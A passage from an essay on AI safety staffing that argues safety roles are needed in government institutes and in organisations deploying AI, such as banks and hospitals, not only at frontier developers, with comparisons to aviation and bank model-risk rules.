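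Government institutes have the strongest need for safety researchers, because only governments can require companies to give access. The White House accord of September 2026, in which the largest American companies agreed to use outside auditors, is voluntary. A law could give officials the powers of a bank supervisor, but those powers would be of little use without staff who understand the models. If most such staff worked for frontier companies, the government would have to rely on the companies' own account of the risks.

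### Safety staff where people use AI

In a 2026 essay, a security specialist at a software company argued against limiting the choice to frontier companies. The specialist calls the belief that safety work ends with the model's developer a "factory-gate fallacy". A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, or a hospital that uses one to sort patients, creates risks that the developer can't see. The model may have access to data it doesn't need, or staff may gradually stop checking its answers.

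Rules in older industries support this. Aircraft makers aren't solely responsible for safety once an airline starts to fly their planes. American bank regulators said in 2011 that a bank must manage the risks of the financial models it uses, even those it buys from others. The EU's AI Act will give organisations that use high-risk systems duties of their own, such as monitoring and human oversight. For a system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week, the essay would let a small firm appoint one part-time person with the authority to switch it off, instead of setting up a safety department.

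In the Swiss-cheese model, these staff add layers of defence that no frontier company can provide. They would help most against ordinary failures, which are numerous and vary between workplaces. The essay concedes that nothing a hospital or bank does could make up for releasing an AI model that can help someone start a pandemic. Some of the dangers Apollo describes also arise inside the developer before anyone else can use a model, when the extra layers would not yet exist.

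The essay argues that the field lacks paid posts rather than people, because training programmes turn away most of their applicants. That is plausible for junior staff, but a bank is unlikely to have an experienced AI safety researcher who can teach them. Many of these jobs also require skills in security, auditing or medicine that alignment researchers usually lack. Training people who already work in those fields would fill the posts without taking senior researchers away from the companies that build the models.
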